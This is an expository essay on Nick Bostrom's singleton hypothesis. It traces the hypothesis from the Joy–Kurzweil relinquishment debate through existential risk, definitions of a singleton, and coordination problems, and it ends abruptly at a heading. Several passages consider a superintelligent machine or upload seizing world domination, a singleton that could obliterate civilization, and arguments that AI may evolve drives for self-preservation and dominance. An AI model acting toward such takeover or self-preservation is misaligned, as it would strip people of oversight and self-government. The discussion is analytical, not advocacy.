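# Nick Bostrom's singleton hypothesis as an early answer to uncontrollable technology

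## Why dangerous technology seemed impossible to control country by country

The singleton hypothesis holds that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A world government would be one example. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term and, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), judged the hypothesis more likely true than not. One reason he gave for favoring a good singleton was that it could solve coordination problems, in which parties following their own incentives produce a result that all would prefer to avoid. In an arms race, for example, each state arms because its rival might, and both end up poorer and no safer. Arms races with future weapons came first on Bostrom's list of such problems, and the worry about them goes back to a public argument that began in the spring of 2000.

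### Joy's proposal and the first replies

In its April 2000 issue, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The Register (2000), a technology news site, reported that Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication arising from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Joy thought these fields more dangerous than the twentieth century's weapons of mass destruction. Building a nuclear bomb takes scarce materials and an effort that only large governments could mount, while an engineered germ may take neither and multiplies without further help once someone releases it.

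In *Promise and Peril* (2000), a reply to Joy's essay, the inventor Ray Kurzweil listed Joy's fears in the order Joy expected them to come true: altered pathogens made in college laboratories, then self-copying machines built on the scale of atoms, then robots more intelligent than people. Joy's remedy was relinquishment, which means deliberately giving up the development of a technology because it is too dangerous. It is not entirely clear how much Joy wanted to give up. Kurzweil took the proposal to cover whole fields such as nanotechnology, but he also reported that both men agreed technology should go on advancing and disagreed about how narrowly to define what should be given up.

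Critics quickly objected, as Bostrom (2005) summarized in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, that bans of this kind were unrealistic, would deprive people of great benefits, and might raise the risk by driving the work underground or into less hesitant parts of the world. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, Max More, a philosopher who founded a movement for enhancing human beings through technology, called Joy's thoughts on the subject unrealistic. Kurzweil argued that a long trend toward smaller devices was leading to nanotechnology in many laboratories with different aims, so no one could cancel it as a single project. He also argued that a country that dropped out would be committing economic suicide, and that abandoning the field would leave the deadly expertise to terrorists and others with the fewest scruples.

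Kurzweil did accept relinquishment on a small scale. He endorsed a guideline from the Foresight Institute, an organization set up to prepare for nanotechnology, against building machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. He also favored designs that require a machine to get its copying instructions from a secure central server. He found reassurance in the example of computer viruses, which also replicate. He estimated that the damage they do is less than a tenth of one percent of the benefits of computers and networks.

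The comparison with computer viruses is weaker than it looks, because computer users could recover from an infection and then improve their defenses, which is how most of those defenses developed. Kurzweil recognized this difficulty and answered that people would respond far more intensely to a threat that could kill on a large scale. Perhaps they would, but such a response would help only if the first release left somebody able to respond.

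### Why a ban leaks

Bostrom addressed that possibility in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper he first drafted in 2001. He mentioned Joy's *Wired* article only in a footnote, as a recent controversy that had drawn attention to some of the same dangers, and thanked Joy in the acknowledgments for discussions. Although the paper is not a rebuttal of Joy, its pages on policy amount to an answer to the proposal, and a less comfortable one than Kurzweil's.

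Bostrom defines an existential risk as a threat that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and severely limit what that life might become. A world war fought with conventional weapons does not qualify, because humanity could recover from it. Bostrom argued that nobody can manage existential risks by trial and error, since there may be no one left to learn from the error. He thought it would be a mistake to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%, though he called this estimate subjective.

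Bostrom put the deliberate misuse of molecular nanotechnology first on his list of ways humanity could suddenly go extinct. This technology would consist of hypothetical machines that build objects, possibly including copies of themselves, with atomic precision. The engineer Eric Drexler described such machines in a 1986 book. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, later argued that non-biological versions are impossible, and most research now called nanotechnology has little to do with them. Bostrom feared bacterium-sized robots that would feed on organic matter and multiply until they had consumed the biosphere. He thought such a robot would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defense against it, and hard to regulate because making it would require neither rare isotopes nor large factories that inspectors could find.

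If Smalley was right, this weapon will never exist. But the reasoning about bans applies to any technology that is cheap, easy to hide and catastrophic after a single release, and biology may supply one. Bostrom cited a case from 2001. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice instead produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect humans, but some scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. The team soon published its results in the open literature.

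Bostrom's first argument against relying on bans was that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. He gave no systematic evidence for this, and it would be doubtful as a universal law, but he limited the claim. He said it holds "at least in today's world", where there are many autonomous powers and relatively little surveillance, and for technologies that do not depend on rare materials or large plants. Nuclear weapons show how much these conditions matter. Bostrom later observed in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that only nine states possess them, partly thanks to treaties. But a bomb also requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make.

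Bostrom thought that imperfectly enforceable regulation may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The harm grows with the quantity released, so a treaty that stops most of the emissions prevents most of the harm. But with robots that replicate in the wild, a single breach could be fatal, so a ban would have to work everywhere.

Some countries will also refuse to join a ban. Even if most states outlawed a destructive form of nanotechnology and enforced the law at home, less scrupulous states could continue developing it. The others might try to buy them off, but Bostrom objected that strategic bargaining can defeat the attempt even when every country would be better off if all joined. A government that knows the treaty is worthless without its signature can hold out for a higher payment, and several governments can do so at once. States are also tempted to leave the work to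 others. Safety from extinction is a public good that protects even those who don't contribute, so states acting separately will tend to supply too little of it.

Some arithmetic shows how demanding a watertight ban is. As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose that 20 states are capable of building a forbidden weapon, that each keeps the ban with 99% reliability in any given year, and that their lapses are independent of one another. The chance that all 20 hold for a year is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times:

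0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If 20 states each have a 99% chance of complying in a given year, independently of one another, the chance of at least one breach is about 18% a year and 87% over ten years. Reducing the yearly figure to 1% would require each state to be 99.95% reliable. An ozone treaty among the same 20 states would work very well at 99% reliability, because it can tolerate one lapse every five years or so.

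The assumption of independence may not hold. If states tend to cheat in the same years, say during a general crisis, the chance of at least one breach in a typical year is lower than 18%. But the number of capable parties is unlikely to stay at 20 if the technology becomes cheaper. With 100 parties of the same reliability, the yearly chance of a breach is about 63%. Better enforcement inside each country would reduce the risk, as would having fewer parties able to decide for themselves. These correspond to the two features of "today's world" on which Bostrom based his pessimism.

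### What Bostrom proposed in 2002

Bostrom's first proposal was international action, not yet a world authority. He wanted a framework in which all people would share the cost of reducing existential risks fairly or, failing that, some system that at least got the work done. He wrote that respect for national sovereignty is no legitimate excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk.

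Since agreement among all states is slow and often impossible, Bostrom also wanted powerful countries to stay ready to use pre-emptive force as a last resort. In the hypothetical case he used to argue for this, a leading laboratory has just built a general assembler, a device that can make a wide range of structures to atomic precision when given a design, some chemicals and energy. Experts can already tell that dangerous replicators will be much easier to build than a reliable defense against them, and plans for such replicators may be available on the Internet. All but the last few stages of the research behind the assembler are in the open literature, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too.

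Bostrom argued that one could then confidently predict that the technology would spread to hostile states, then hate groups, and perhaps eventually "lone psychopaths", until somebody released a replicator that destroyed the biosphere. The only way to prevent this, he argued, was to stop assemblers from spreading until defenses were in place. He called for temporary but effective limits on their use and thorough monitoring, rather than a ban. He hoped most nations would join the coalition willingly. It would pressure those that refused and, if persuasion failed, threaten or use force.

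Bostrom held that the need to prevent the destruction of humankind overrides the normal prohibition on violating a country's sovereignty. He thought a state that goes ahead with a dangerous technology without adequate regulation commits an act of aggression even if it has attacked no one, because it endangers the rest of the world more than it would by firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. Any intervention should be no larger than necessary, and the country's people, many of them blameless, might be owed compensation afterwards. He wanted the public to debate these questions in advance because democracies find it hard to act before a danger has been demonstrated, and in this case the demonstration might destroy humankind.

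The conclusion is hard to resist within the hypothetical because Bostrom stipulates the facts that real governments would dispute. By the same reasoning, a coalition that overestimated the danger would attack a country that threatened nobody. A state advanced enough to build assemblers may also be strong enough to make attacking it ruinous, particularly if it has nuclear weapons. And force can stop only the violations that somebody detects in time, so a policy meant to rescue the ban needs monitoring about as reliable as the ban itself did.

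Much of the paper's later influence comes from a milder proposal, which Bostrom named differential technological development. If people cannot stop a technology, they may still affect how soon it arrives and what arrives before it. Bostrom proposed that they try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For nanotechnology, this means deploying defenses before many independent powers acquire the means of attack. For biology, it means promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

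Bostrom applied the same reasoning to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in virtually every field. He thought it worth having early, even though his own list of ways to go extinct included a badly programmed superintelligence. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually anyway, and that a superintelligence could speed up work on nanotechnology enough to shorten the time between nanotechnology weapons and the defenses against them. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer, with one main exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to create an upload, a human mind transferred to a computer by scanning a brain and running a working model of it, so someone who thought uploading was the better way to reach superintelligence might prefer to have nanotechnology first. Bostrom also wanted to promote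 surveillance technology, because it makes regulation enforceable. He conceded in a note that dictators could use it too, and recommended that citizens be able to watch the agencies that watch them.

One advantage of the proposal is that it does not require everyone to obey. A single funder or laboratory can shift the order of inventions a little, and a delay helps even if every possible technology is eventually invented. The proposal's weakness is that somebody must know beforehand which research leads to protection and which to weapons, and much research leads to both. Bostrom later conceded that developing technologies in a good order provides time but cannot by itself solve a problem in which destruction stays easier than defense for a long period.

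For dangers of that lasting kind, the 2002 paper also suggested that governments gradually stop seeking national security through unilateral strength and instead build an integrated international security system that could prevent arms races and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Bostrom did not describe the system, and he left the question of which policies might lead to it outside the paper's scope. He therefore did not settle who would command it or what would happen when a great power refused its orders.

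### The order of the texts

Bostrom returned to these questions over almost two decades:

- 2001–2002: He drafted and then published *Existential Risks*, whose appendix, on a different danger, already names the singleton.
- 2004: Bostrom, in *The future of human evolution*, argued that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could keep evolution from gradually eliminating everything that people care about.
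- 2005–2006: He wrote *What is a Singleton?*, dated 2005 on his website, and published it in a philosophy journal in 2006. In a note he described it as a write-up of informal remarks that he had published in 2002.
- 2014: He took up the idea again in the book *Superintelligence*, at pages 104–107 according to the entry on the singleton at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.
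- 2019: He published *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the possibility that some future invention will devastate civilization unless states acquire far stronger powers of policing and global governance.

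## What counts as a singleton

Bostrom borrowed the term "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, to describe a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He wrote that the agency's powers would include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. By this definition the singleton is the world order itself, but Bostrom also uses the word for the agency at the top, as when he writes that a superintelligent machine could be one.

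### The definition, clause by clause

A singleton may contain any number of governments, companies and private people that make their own decisions, provided that none of them has power equal to or greater than that of the agency at the highest level. A federal state works this way on a smaller scale. Towns and provinces run many of their own affairs, and a national authority settles disputes between them.

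A singleton can be made up of many people and offices, because Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as a possible singleton. Most democracies divide sovereign power among a legislature, an executive and courts and still act as one state toward the outside world, although the philosopher Thomas Hobbes held in the seventeenth century that dividing such power destroys it. Presumably several institutions form a single agency as long as they accept a common procedure for reaching final decisions, and would stop being one if they raised armies against one another.

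Bostrom says he uses "agency" in a broad sense. According to the EA Forum entry on the singleton, humanity would have to "behave roughly like a coherent agent" to qualify. This criterion concerns behavior and does not specify what kind of entity makes the decisions.

If a singleton must literally be able to prevent any threat, there can probably be no singletons at all. In *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), the blogger at Technically Exists doubted that an agency could have this power, since there may be threats that eventually destroy an agency whatever it does. One such threat may be the collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, which some physicists have speculated could happen. Bostrom himself described the result in 2002 as a bubble of destruction expanding at the speed of light, which no government would see coming.

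Bostrom seems to have meant something narrower. He says that to count as a singleton, a superintelligent machine would have to be so powerful that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. On this reading, the relevant threats come from rivals and rebels, and a singleton may still be powerless against physical forces.

A singleton may be temporary. Bostrom wrote only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. It could control every present rival and still lose its position centuries later, or it could choose to give up its power.

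Bostrom's 2002 paper helps explain why taxation and territory serve as examples for an idea meant to cover machines as well as governments. In it, he worried that people who spend part of their resources on things they enjoy would lose out to competitors who spend everything on growth. One remedy he mentioned was to tax the competitors. An agency that decides who pays tax and who gets land can influence which ways of life survive without managing anything else in detail.

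The definition also depends on distance. Bostrom wrote that many singletons could exist in the universe if they were too far apart for any causal contact. But a government that ruled the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. Such a colony would be a second power at the highest level, and the arms races that the government had ended on Earth could start again between planets.

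Bostrom did not say how near "within reach" is. Signals from Mars reach Earth within half an hour, so if any causal contact is enough, a self-governing settlement of a few hundred people there would prevent an Earth government from being a singleton, even if the settlers could not hurt anyone. Asking whether the outsiders could interfere seems closer to his purpose. On either reading, the people of Earth could be wrong about whether they live in a singleton, since they might have neighbors they have not detected.

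### The kinds of singleton

Bostrom's political examples are a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. In the republic, the agency is the set of institutions through which the inhabitants or their representatives make decisions. In the dictatorship, it is the ruler and whatever apparatus carries out the ruler's orders. Generals often overthrow their own dictators, so a world dictator would qualify only with a reliable way of preventing coups.

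A friendly superintelligent machine could also be a singleton if it were powerful enough. So could a "transcending upload", an uploaded human mind enhanced to superintelligence, if it achieved world domination. In his 2002 version, Bostrom imagined an upload that finds ways to make itself smarter, gets better at finding them, and soon becomes superintelligent while everyone else remains at a roughly human level. It could then stop others from uploading.

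Uploads and machines look like the clearest agencies on the list, since each is one mind with one set of goals. However, they can copy themselves almost instantly. A million copies of one upload, working in different places on different problems, might come to disagree. Whether they still formed a single agency would depend on how they settled their disagreements.

The remaining examples have nobody in charge. In one, every person or culture that becomes advanced enough ends up with the same basic values. Bostrom wrote that these values and everyone who holds them would together be an agency in his broad sense.

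In the other, a single self-enforcing moral code spreads over the world. The code might require its followers to favor one another. If enough people accept it and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, joining may be in everyone else's interest.

A small model, which is not Bostrom's and uses invented numbers, shows how this could work. Suppose that following the code costs a person 2 units a year, and that a person would receive 10 units a year in favors if everyone else were a follower. If a fraction *p* of the population follows the code, then

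net gain from joining = 10*p* − 2

Joining benefits a person once *p* exceeds 20%. Below that level, followers are worse off for following the code and it tends to die out, while above it each convert makes joining more attractive to the next person. But somebody might pretend to follow the code and collect the favors without making the sacrifice it requires. If followers detect a fraction *d* of the pretenders and refuse to help them, a pretender gains 10*p*(1 − *d*), and following the code is better than pretending only when 10*pd* is greater than 2. The example therefore depends on monitoring, because even if everyone else complied, followers would have to detect more than one pretender in five.

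Bostrom added that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behavior at the level of world society, because a rule to greet fellow followers politely could spread by the same mechanism without coordinating anything important.

It is doubtful whether a code or a set of shared values is an agency at all. In the comments on *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), a blog post by the artificial intelligence theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one reader pointed out that Bostrom's examples included a shared moral code. Another replied that if the definition is that broad, we already live in a singleton. The reply points to a real weakness but goes too far, because the moral rules that most people share today do not stop states from arming against one another, and Bostrom's example requires coordination on that scale.

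Shared values do not guarantee coordination. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a crash, but they will still crash if one swerves to her left and the other to his right. People who hold the same value can also want incompatible things. If every culture came to prize its own glory above everything else, their values would have converged, but they would have reason to fight.

Sincere followers of a moral code will also disagree about how it applies to cases its founders did not foresee, and someone has to decide between them. If a court decides and everyone obeys, the court looks like the agency, or at least an indispensable part of it. If nobody decides, two groups of followers may treat each other as violators. So the two leaderless examples probably work best as accounts of how a singleton could arise or hold together. Bostrom himself introduced the convergence of values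 as another way a singleton could form. If he had counted any world with widely shared norms as a singleton, the singleton hypothesis would be much easier to satisfy and much less informative about the future.

### Why a singleton may leave people alone

Bostrom argued that a singleton need not be monolithic and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democratic state does. A superintelligent machine acting as a singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life and enforce only background conditions such as basic security. A singleton might even increase the diversity of its inhabitants if that served its goals. Bostrom accepted that some singletons would have the typical faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and micromanagement, but he thought it a mistake to assume that all of them would.

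Bostrom went further in *Superintelligence* (2014), saying that a singleton could very strictly limit its own use of power. For example, it might only ensure that everyone followed certain rules in an international treaty.

A singleton might obliterate civilization upon coming to power, according to the entry on the term at the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making artificial intelligence safe. It would still count as a singleton, just as a tolerant one would, because the definition covers only what a singleton is able to do.

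That distinction matters in political philosophy as well. Philip Pettit, a theorist of republican government, has argued that people are unfree if a master could interfere with them at will, even if the master is kind and never does. One reader of *Singletons Rule OK* similarly wrote that a singleton is an absolute power no matter how people control it. Bostrom's hidden machine might be pleasant to live under, but people would have no remedy if that changed. A democratic singleton would differ only if people's control over it were real and lasting.

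### World government, hegemony and federation

Bostrom described a world government as only one type of singleton among many, but some world governments would not be singletons. For example, a world parliament with legal authority over every country would not be one if it had no means of making any of them obey. In 1919 the sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. Bostrom's definition does not require legitimacy, and it replaces the territory with everything in reach. A tyrant could therefore head a singleton even if the whole world regarded him as a usurper.

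The United Nations is even further from being a singleton. It fails on both of Bostrom's examples of control, taxation and territory. It cannot tax, and it depends on dues from its member states, some of which pay late. Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a binding resolution. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the General Assembly declared the referendum behind the annexation invalid, but Russia kept the territory.

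A dominant superpower with nuclear-armed rivals is a hegemon, a leading state whose wishes others often follow, but not a singleton. It cannot tax its rivals or redraw their borders against their will, and they could destroy it. Better missile defenses or a larger economy would make it a singleton only if they removed the rivals' ability to resist.

The years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, are harder to classify. In *Superintelligent takeover*, an article that draws heavily on Bostrom's 2014 book, Ben Walker assumed that the United States could have used its nuclear advantage to create a singleton, and wrote that human considerations kept it from doing so.

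Members of an online reading group on the book disagreed about this in the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One thought the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and quickly building more. Another answered that the Soviet Union had good air defenses and had already survived the loss of much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. He expected losing a few more cities would have given the Soviet Union a reason to overrun the rest of Europe.

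The second view seems more plausible for the first year or so, when there were very few bombs. But even if the first is right, and the United States could have prevented the main threat to its supremacy, the Soviet Union went on governing itself and developed its own bomb. There were still two independent powers at the highest level, so the world was not a singleton. At most, the United States had an opportunity to create one. Bostrom's unobtrusive machine is different because it would intervene if anyone began to challenge it.

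A world federation would leave many decisions to its members, but it could still be a singleton. A right to secede is harder to reconcile with being one. The European Union could not stop the United Kingdom from leaving in 2020. If members of a world federation could leave in the same way and take their armies with them, the federation would lack the power to prevent internal threats to its supremacy.

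However, the answer depends more on who controls the weapons after a member leaves than on the text of the constitution. If the federation kept all the heavy weapons and could still enforce its most important rules on former members, leaving would resemble a change of local government, and the federation would remain supreme. If it was strong enough to stop a secession but let a fully independent state form, it was a singleton until then and gave up that position voluntarily.

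### How the wording changed

Bostrom wrote about converging civilizations before he had a settled name for a singleton. The word "singleton" does not appear in his essay *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997, last revised September 1998), in which he asked why no alien civilization seems to have colonized our part of the galaxy. Among billions of civilizations, it would be extraordinary if none had sent out self-copying probes, unless something made them all decide alike. He suggested that every advanced civilization might develop superintelligences, and that these might all discover the same good reason against indiscriminate colonization. The superintelligences could then take power or persuade their governments. He called the general idea the strong convergence hypothesis.

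The same essay contains a "track hypothesis", according to which civilizations like ours can follow only one or a few courses of development in the long run, and rarely leave a course once they are on it. Bostrom illustrated this with two imaginary religions, one or the other of which arises in every civilization. Whichever arises uses drugs and implanted electrodes to strengthen its hold and win converts until it dominates the planet.

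Convergence resembles the later example of a singleton that forms through shared values. But convergence makes different civilizations similar, even if they never meet, whereas a singleton unites a single civilization, which need not resemble any other.

The word "singleton" was in use by September 1998. In a mailing-list message, *Re: List of Zone Barriers*, Bostrom (1998) quoted a definition he had already written of a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition". Only physical nature and the singleton's own standards constrain its behavior. Yudkowsky had taken Bostrom's view to imply a world without competition, and Bostrom corrected him by saying that a singleton could choose to have fierce competition inside itself.

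This early definition avoids the problem of physical threats, since it explicitly allows nature to constrain a singleton. It is less clear about rebels, because it excludes only external competition. Bostrom's 1998 "singleton thesis" also made a bolder claim, that a permanent singleton would form in the non-distant future. In the later *What is a Singleton?*, he predicted only that one would form eventually and treated permanence as a separate possibility.

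*Existential Risks* (2002) used "singleton" at the end of its appendix for an order with "only one independent agent" at the highest level of organization. Bostrom already wrote there that a singleton need not be a monolith, and gave a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence as examples. His later definition replaced the independent agent with a decision-making agency, so that moral codes and shared values could count as singletons, and specified the powers over threats, taxation and territory.

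*Superintelligence* shifted the emphasis again, defining a singleton as some form of agency able to solve all major global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples included a tyranny, a dominant artificial intelligence, a strong set of global norms with effective means of enforcement, and even an alien overlord.

### Solving coordination problems

*What is a Singleton?* first defines a singleton by its supremacy, without mentioning the ability to solve global coordination problems. Bostrom says all singletons share this ability and calls it their one essential property. By 2014, he was using it as the definition. The two definitions are equivalent only if supremacy always brings this ability, which Bostrom did not prove.

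A ruler who can prevent every threat to their own supremacy can presumably stop two provinces from starting an arms race, since either might use the weapons against the ruler, and can presumably also stop a germ that could kill everyone. But overfishing does not endanger a well-defended dictatorship. A world dictator might completely control the army and the tax system and still fail to save the fish, because officials lie about the catch and nobody at the top can tell. Such a regime has all the powers listed in the earlier definition, but it arguably lacks the ability to solve global coordination problems, which Bostrom thought essential.

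If ten independent states could sign treaties that none of them could break, they could end arms races and protect the oceans without appointing anyone to rule them. They might well form a singleton by the 2014 standard, if their treaties count as a form of agency. It is hard to say whether they would meet the earlier standard, since the states still decide separately whether to sign.

The definition affects how much the idea can explain. If a singleton must by definition be able to solve coordination problems, then it could trivially end arms races, and the hard question is whether one can exist. If a singleton is simply a supreme power, one is easier to picture, but someone must then show that it would be competent. The earlier definition is more useful because it keeps these two questions apart.

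### A matter of degree

Words such as "effective" and "major" allow for degrees of control. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, the user diegocaleiro proposed a very limited singleton, a "specialist" that could resist abrupt changes in evolution and do nothing else. He thought this would be enough to protect happiness and consciousness from competitors that care only about efficiency. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that such a singleton would not be very important and that he was not sure what it would mean.

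Christiano's doubt seems justified. To stop a group that has powerful weapons and sets out to replace everyone else, an agency must be able to defeat those weapons. An agency that can defeat any such group's weapons is supreme in general, even though it may use its power for only one narrow purpose.

Security also comes in degrees. A world government with a 1% chance of being overthrown each year has only about a 37% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance were one in ten thousand, it would have about a 99% chance of lasting a century, but only about a 37% chance of lasting ten thousand years. Neither government is completely secure, but the second is clearly much closer to being a singleton. Bostrom did not specify how low the risk must be for a government to count as a singleton, so people who agree on all the facts about a future world order could still disagree about whether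 the singleton hypothesis had come true.

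## The problems that only a single top authority is said to solve

Bostrom's first paper to mention the singleton, *Existential Risks* (2002), connects it to the dangers of evolution. The word appears only in the last two steps of the appendix, which describes how competition could slowly eliminate everything people value. The paper discusses arms races elsewhere without connecting them to the singleton. The later *What is a Singleton?* puts arms races first and evolution last in its list of four things a good singleton could avoid: dangerous arms races, a race to colonize space that burns up its resources, extreme inequality, and evolution toward a dystopia.

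Bostrom linked the singleton to preventing waste before he linked it to controlling weapons. In November 1998, while still looking for a good definition, he told a mailing list that a singleton had more to do with global efficiency than with unity of mind. As an example of what a singleton would rule out, he gave the Darwinian race to colonize space that the economist Robin Hanson had described that year. This order matters for judging the idea because states have sometimes limited their weapons by treaty, but no one has yet negotiated a treaty to limit natural selection.

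### Evolution as the original problem

The appendix has eleven steps, which Bostrom offered as "a suggestive narrative minus literary embellishments" rather than a proof. He began by warning against the assumption that evolution always leads to higher forms of life. Evolution on Earth led from simple replicators to human beings, but this one case is weak evidence of where evolution usually leads, because anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where something similar happened.

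Human evolution has not stopped, Bostrom continued, but it seems to have because a human generation takes at least fifteen years or so. Uploads and intelligent machines could evolve much faster. They would not have to wait that long to reproduce, and they could foresee some of the selection pressures on them and modify themselves instead of waiting for competitors to displace them.

The danger comes from a gap between what people value and what is productive. Bostrom used the word "hobbies" for activities that are unproductive or less productive than they could be. Music and long conversations with friends might be hobbies in this sense. An agent with hobbies has fewer resources left for growth than one without. Bostrom considered the objection that play evolved in humans and other primates although it looks unproductive. He replied that play was presumably useful to the animals that engaged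 in it, and that nothing guarantees that the useful activities of the future will be ones people now value, or even that they will involve consciousness.

Bostrom distinguished two senses of "outcompeted". A type of agent is outcompeted in the relative sense if it owns a shrinking fraction of all colonized resources, and in the absolute sense if its possessions shrink until it becomes extinct.

As an illustration with invented figures, take two societies that start out equally rich. One grows at 3% a year. The other subsidizes the things it values and grows at 2%. After *t* years, the second society's share of their combined wealth is

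share = 1.02ᵗ / (1.02ᵗ + 1.03ᵗ)

The slower society's share falls from 50% to about 27% in 100 years and to less than 1% in 500. This loss is only relative, because by then the society is about 20,000 times richer than when it began.

Bostrom thought that whether a relative decline counts as an existential disaster depends on how much of the future goes to types of agent that people do not regard as valuable. But the slower society's neighbor is by then more than a hundred times richer, and could take its wealth unless someone enforces property rights almost perfectly, and eventually over cosmic distances, which he thought hard to do. Without such enforcement, he feared, the hobbyists would die out.

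### Mindless outsourcers and endless work

Bostrom developed the argument further in *The future of human evolution* (2004), which describes two scenarios in which society becomes ever more advanced but loses everything worth having.

In the scenario of the mindless outsourcers, people upload themselves and make many copies. Researchers learn to separate minds into modules, such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds. In a passage that Kaj Sotala quotes in *Technology will destroy human nature*, an upload wonders why it needs to know arithmetic when it can buy the service from a specialist. The same reasoning applies to one skill after another. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are like people who knit their own sweaters, and they are outcompeted by those that don't. The economy may eventually contain structures far more intricate and intelligent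 than any today, but nobody whose welfare matters.

In the other scenario, minds stay conscious, but humor, love, games, art and friendship disappear because they no longer help anyone compete. Some of these pleasures may have evolved partly as displays, since it is hard to fake the health and intelligence needed to dance well or tell a good joke. If future minds could prove their abilities more easily, for example by opening themselves to inspection, such displays would be a waste of time. Life could then become unbroken, repetitive work.

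Both scenarios are speculative, but competition has imposed an unwelcome way of life before. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the rise of agriculture as an example of a change that almost nobody would have chosen. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. But farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory, and hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Nobody could have arranged a worldwide agreement to keep foraging. Competition can therefore override what people want, although the result need not stay bad, since many descendants of those farmers now live longer and more comfortably than foragers did.

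Modern societies also keep many practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi mentioned that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi suspected, however, that the present freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. Most people now live far above subsistence, but if there is a limit to how much wealth a given stock of resources can yield, population growth could eventually use up the surplus. Technology also changes too quickly now for selection to weed out institutions that are inefficient at any one level of technology, but selection would have time to do so if progress slowed down.

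Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich questioned the comparison with natural selection itself in *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that evolution will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. They argued that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it more from above, and they treated AI development as closer to domestication. This is a good reason not to expect machines to turn out like wild animals, but it is a weaker reply to Bostrom, who assumed from the start that agents would foresee their own evolution and thought that this would speed it up. Breeders also compete, so a farmer who bred cows only for contentment would lose business to neighbors who bred them for milk.

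### Changing what succeeds

One response would be to prevent the unwanted types from arising. Bostrom argued in 2004 that this is unlikely to be enough, because a few who slip through can multiply, much as a self-copying weapon can defeat a leaky ban. Some people may want to become ruthlessly efficient, or may get there by small steps that each look harmless. At the growth rates used above, a group that began with one millionth of everyone else's wealth would overtake them in about 1,400 years, though digital minds might need far less time.

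Bostrom therefore proposed to change the fitness function, the rules that determine which types gain resources and descendants. This policy can work without catching every ruthless agent, as long as ruthlessness brings no advantage. In the example of the two societies, an annual tax moving half a percent of the faster society's wealth to the slower one would let both grow at 2.5% and keep equal shares of the total wealth indefinitely.

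A third society that starts as rich as each of the others, grows at 3% and pays no tax would increase its share from a third to about 45% in 100 years and 85% in 500. The tax protects the hobbyists from their neighbor, but it makes the two together weaker than the outsider. A country can subsidize what it values for a long time, but it loses ground to rivals that do not. For this reason Bostrom concluded that directed evolution may work only if there is a single independent agent at the highest level.

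The conclusion holds only if a party that falls behind eventually loses everything. A small country that nobody can invade could carry on as before even if its share of world output shrank for centuries. Bostrom's argument is therefore much stronger in a world where attack is easier than defense.

### The arms-race game

Arms races are a more familiar kind of competition, and a simple game between two states shows why they are hard to stop. The numbers are invented and represent how good each outcome is for each state, with state A's number first.

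| | B restrains itself | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. A is better off arming in either case, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore arm and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both held back. Better leaders would not necessarily avoid this outcome, because each state is responding sensibly to the other.

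Suppose someone imposes a penalty *f* on any state that arms. Arming then yields 4 − *f* against a restrained rival and 2 − *f* against an armed one. If *f* is greater than 1, restraint is the better choice whatever the other state does. If both states believe the threat, nobody has to carry it out. If inspectors discover only half of violations, the penalty must be greater than 2 to have the same effect.

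Citizens of a country can rely on courts and police to impose penalties of this kind, but two great powers have no authority above them. A third state could try, but it would have to be strong enough to withstand their retaliation, and punishing a great power is burdensome, so every other state would prefer that somebody else did it. This creates a second coordination problem. A singleton would solve both, since by definition it can enforce its decisions without fear of retaliation. But the game requires only a penalty greater than 1, and the source of that penalty need not control anything else.

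### Burning the cosmic commons

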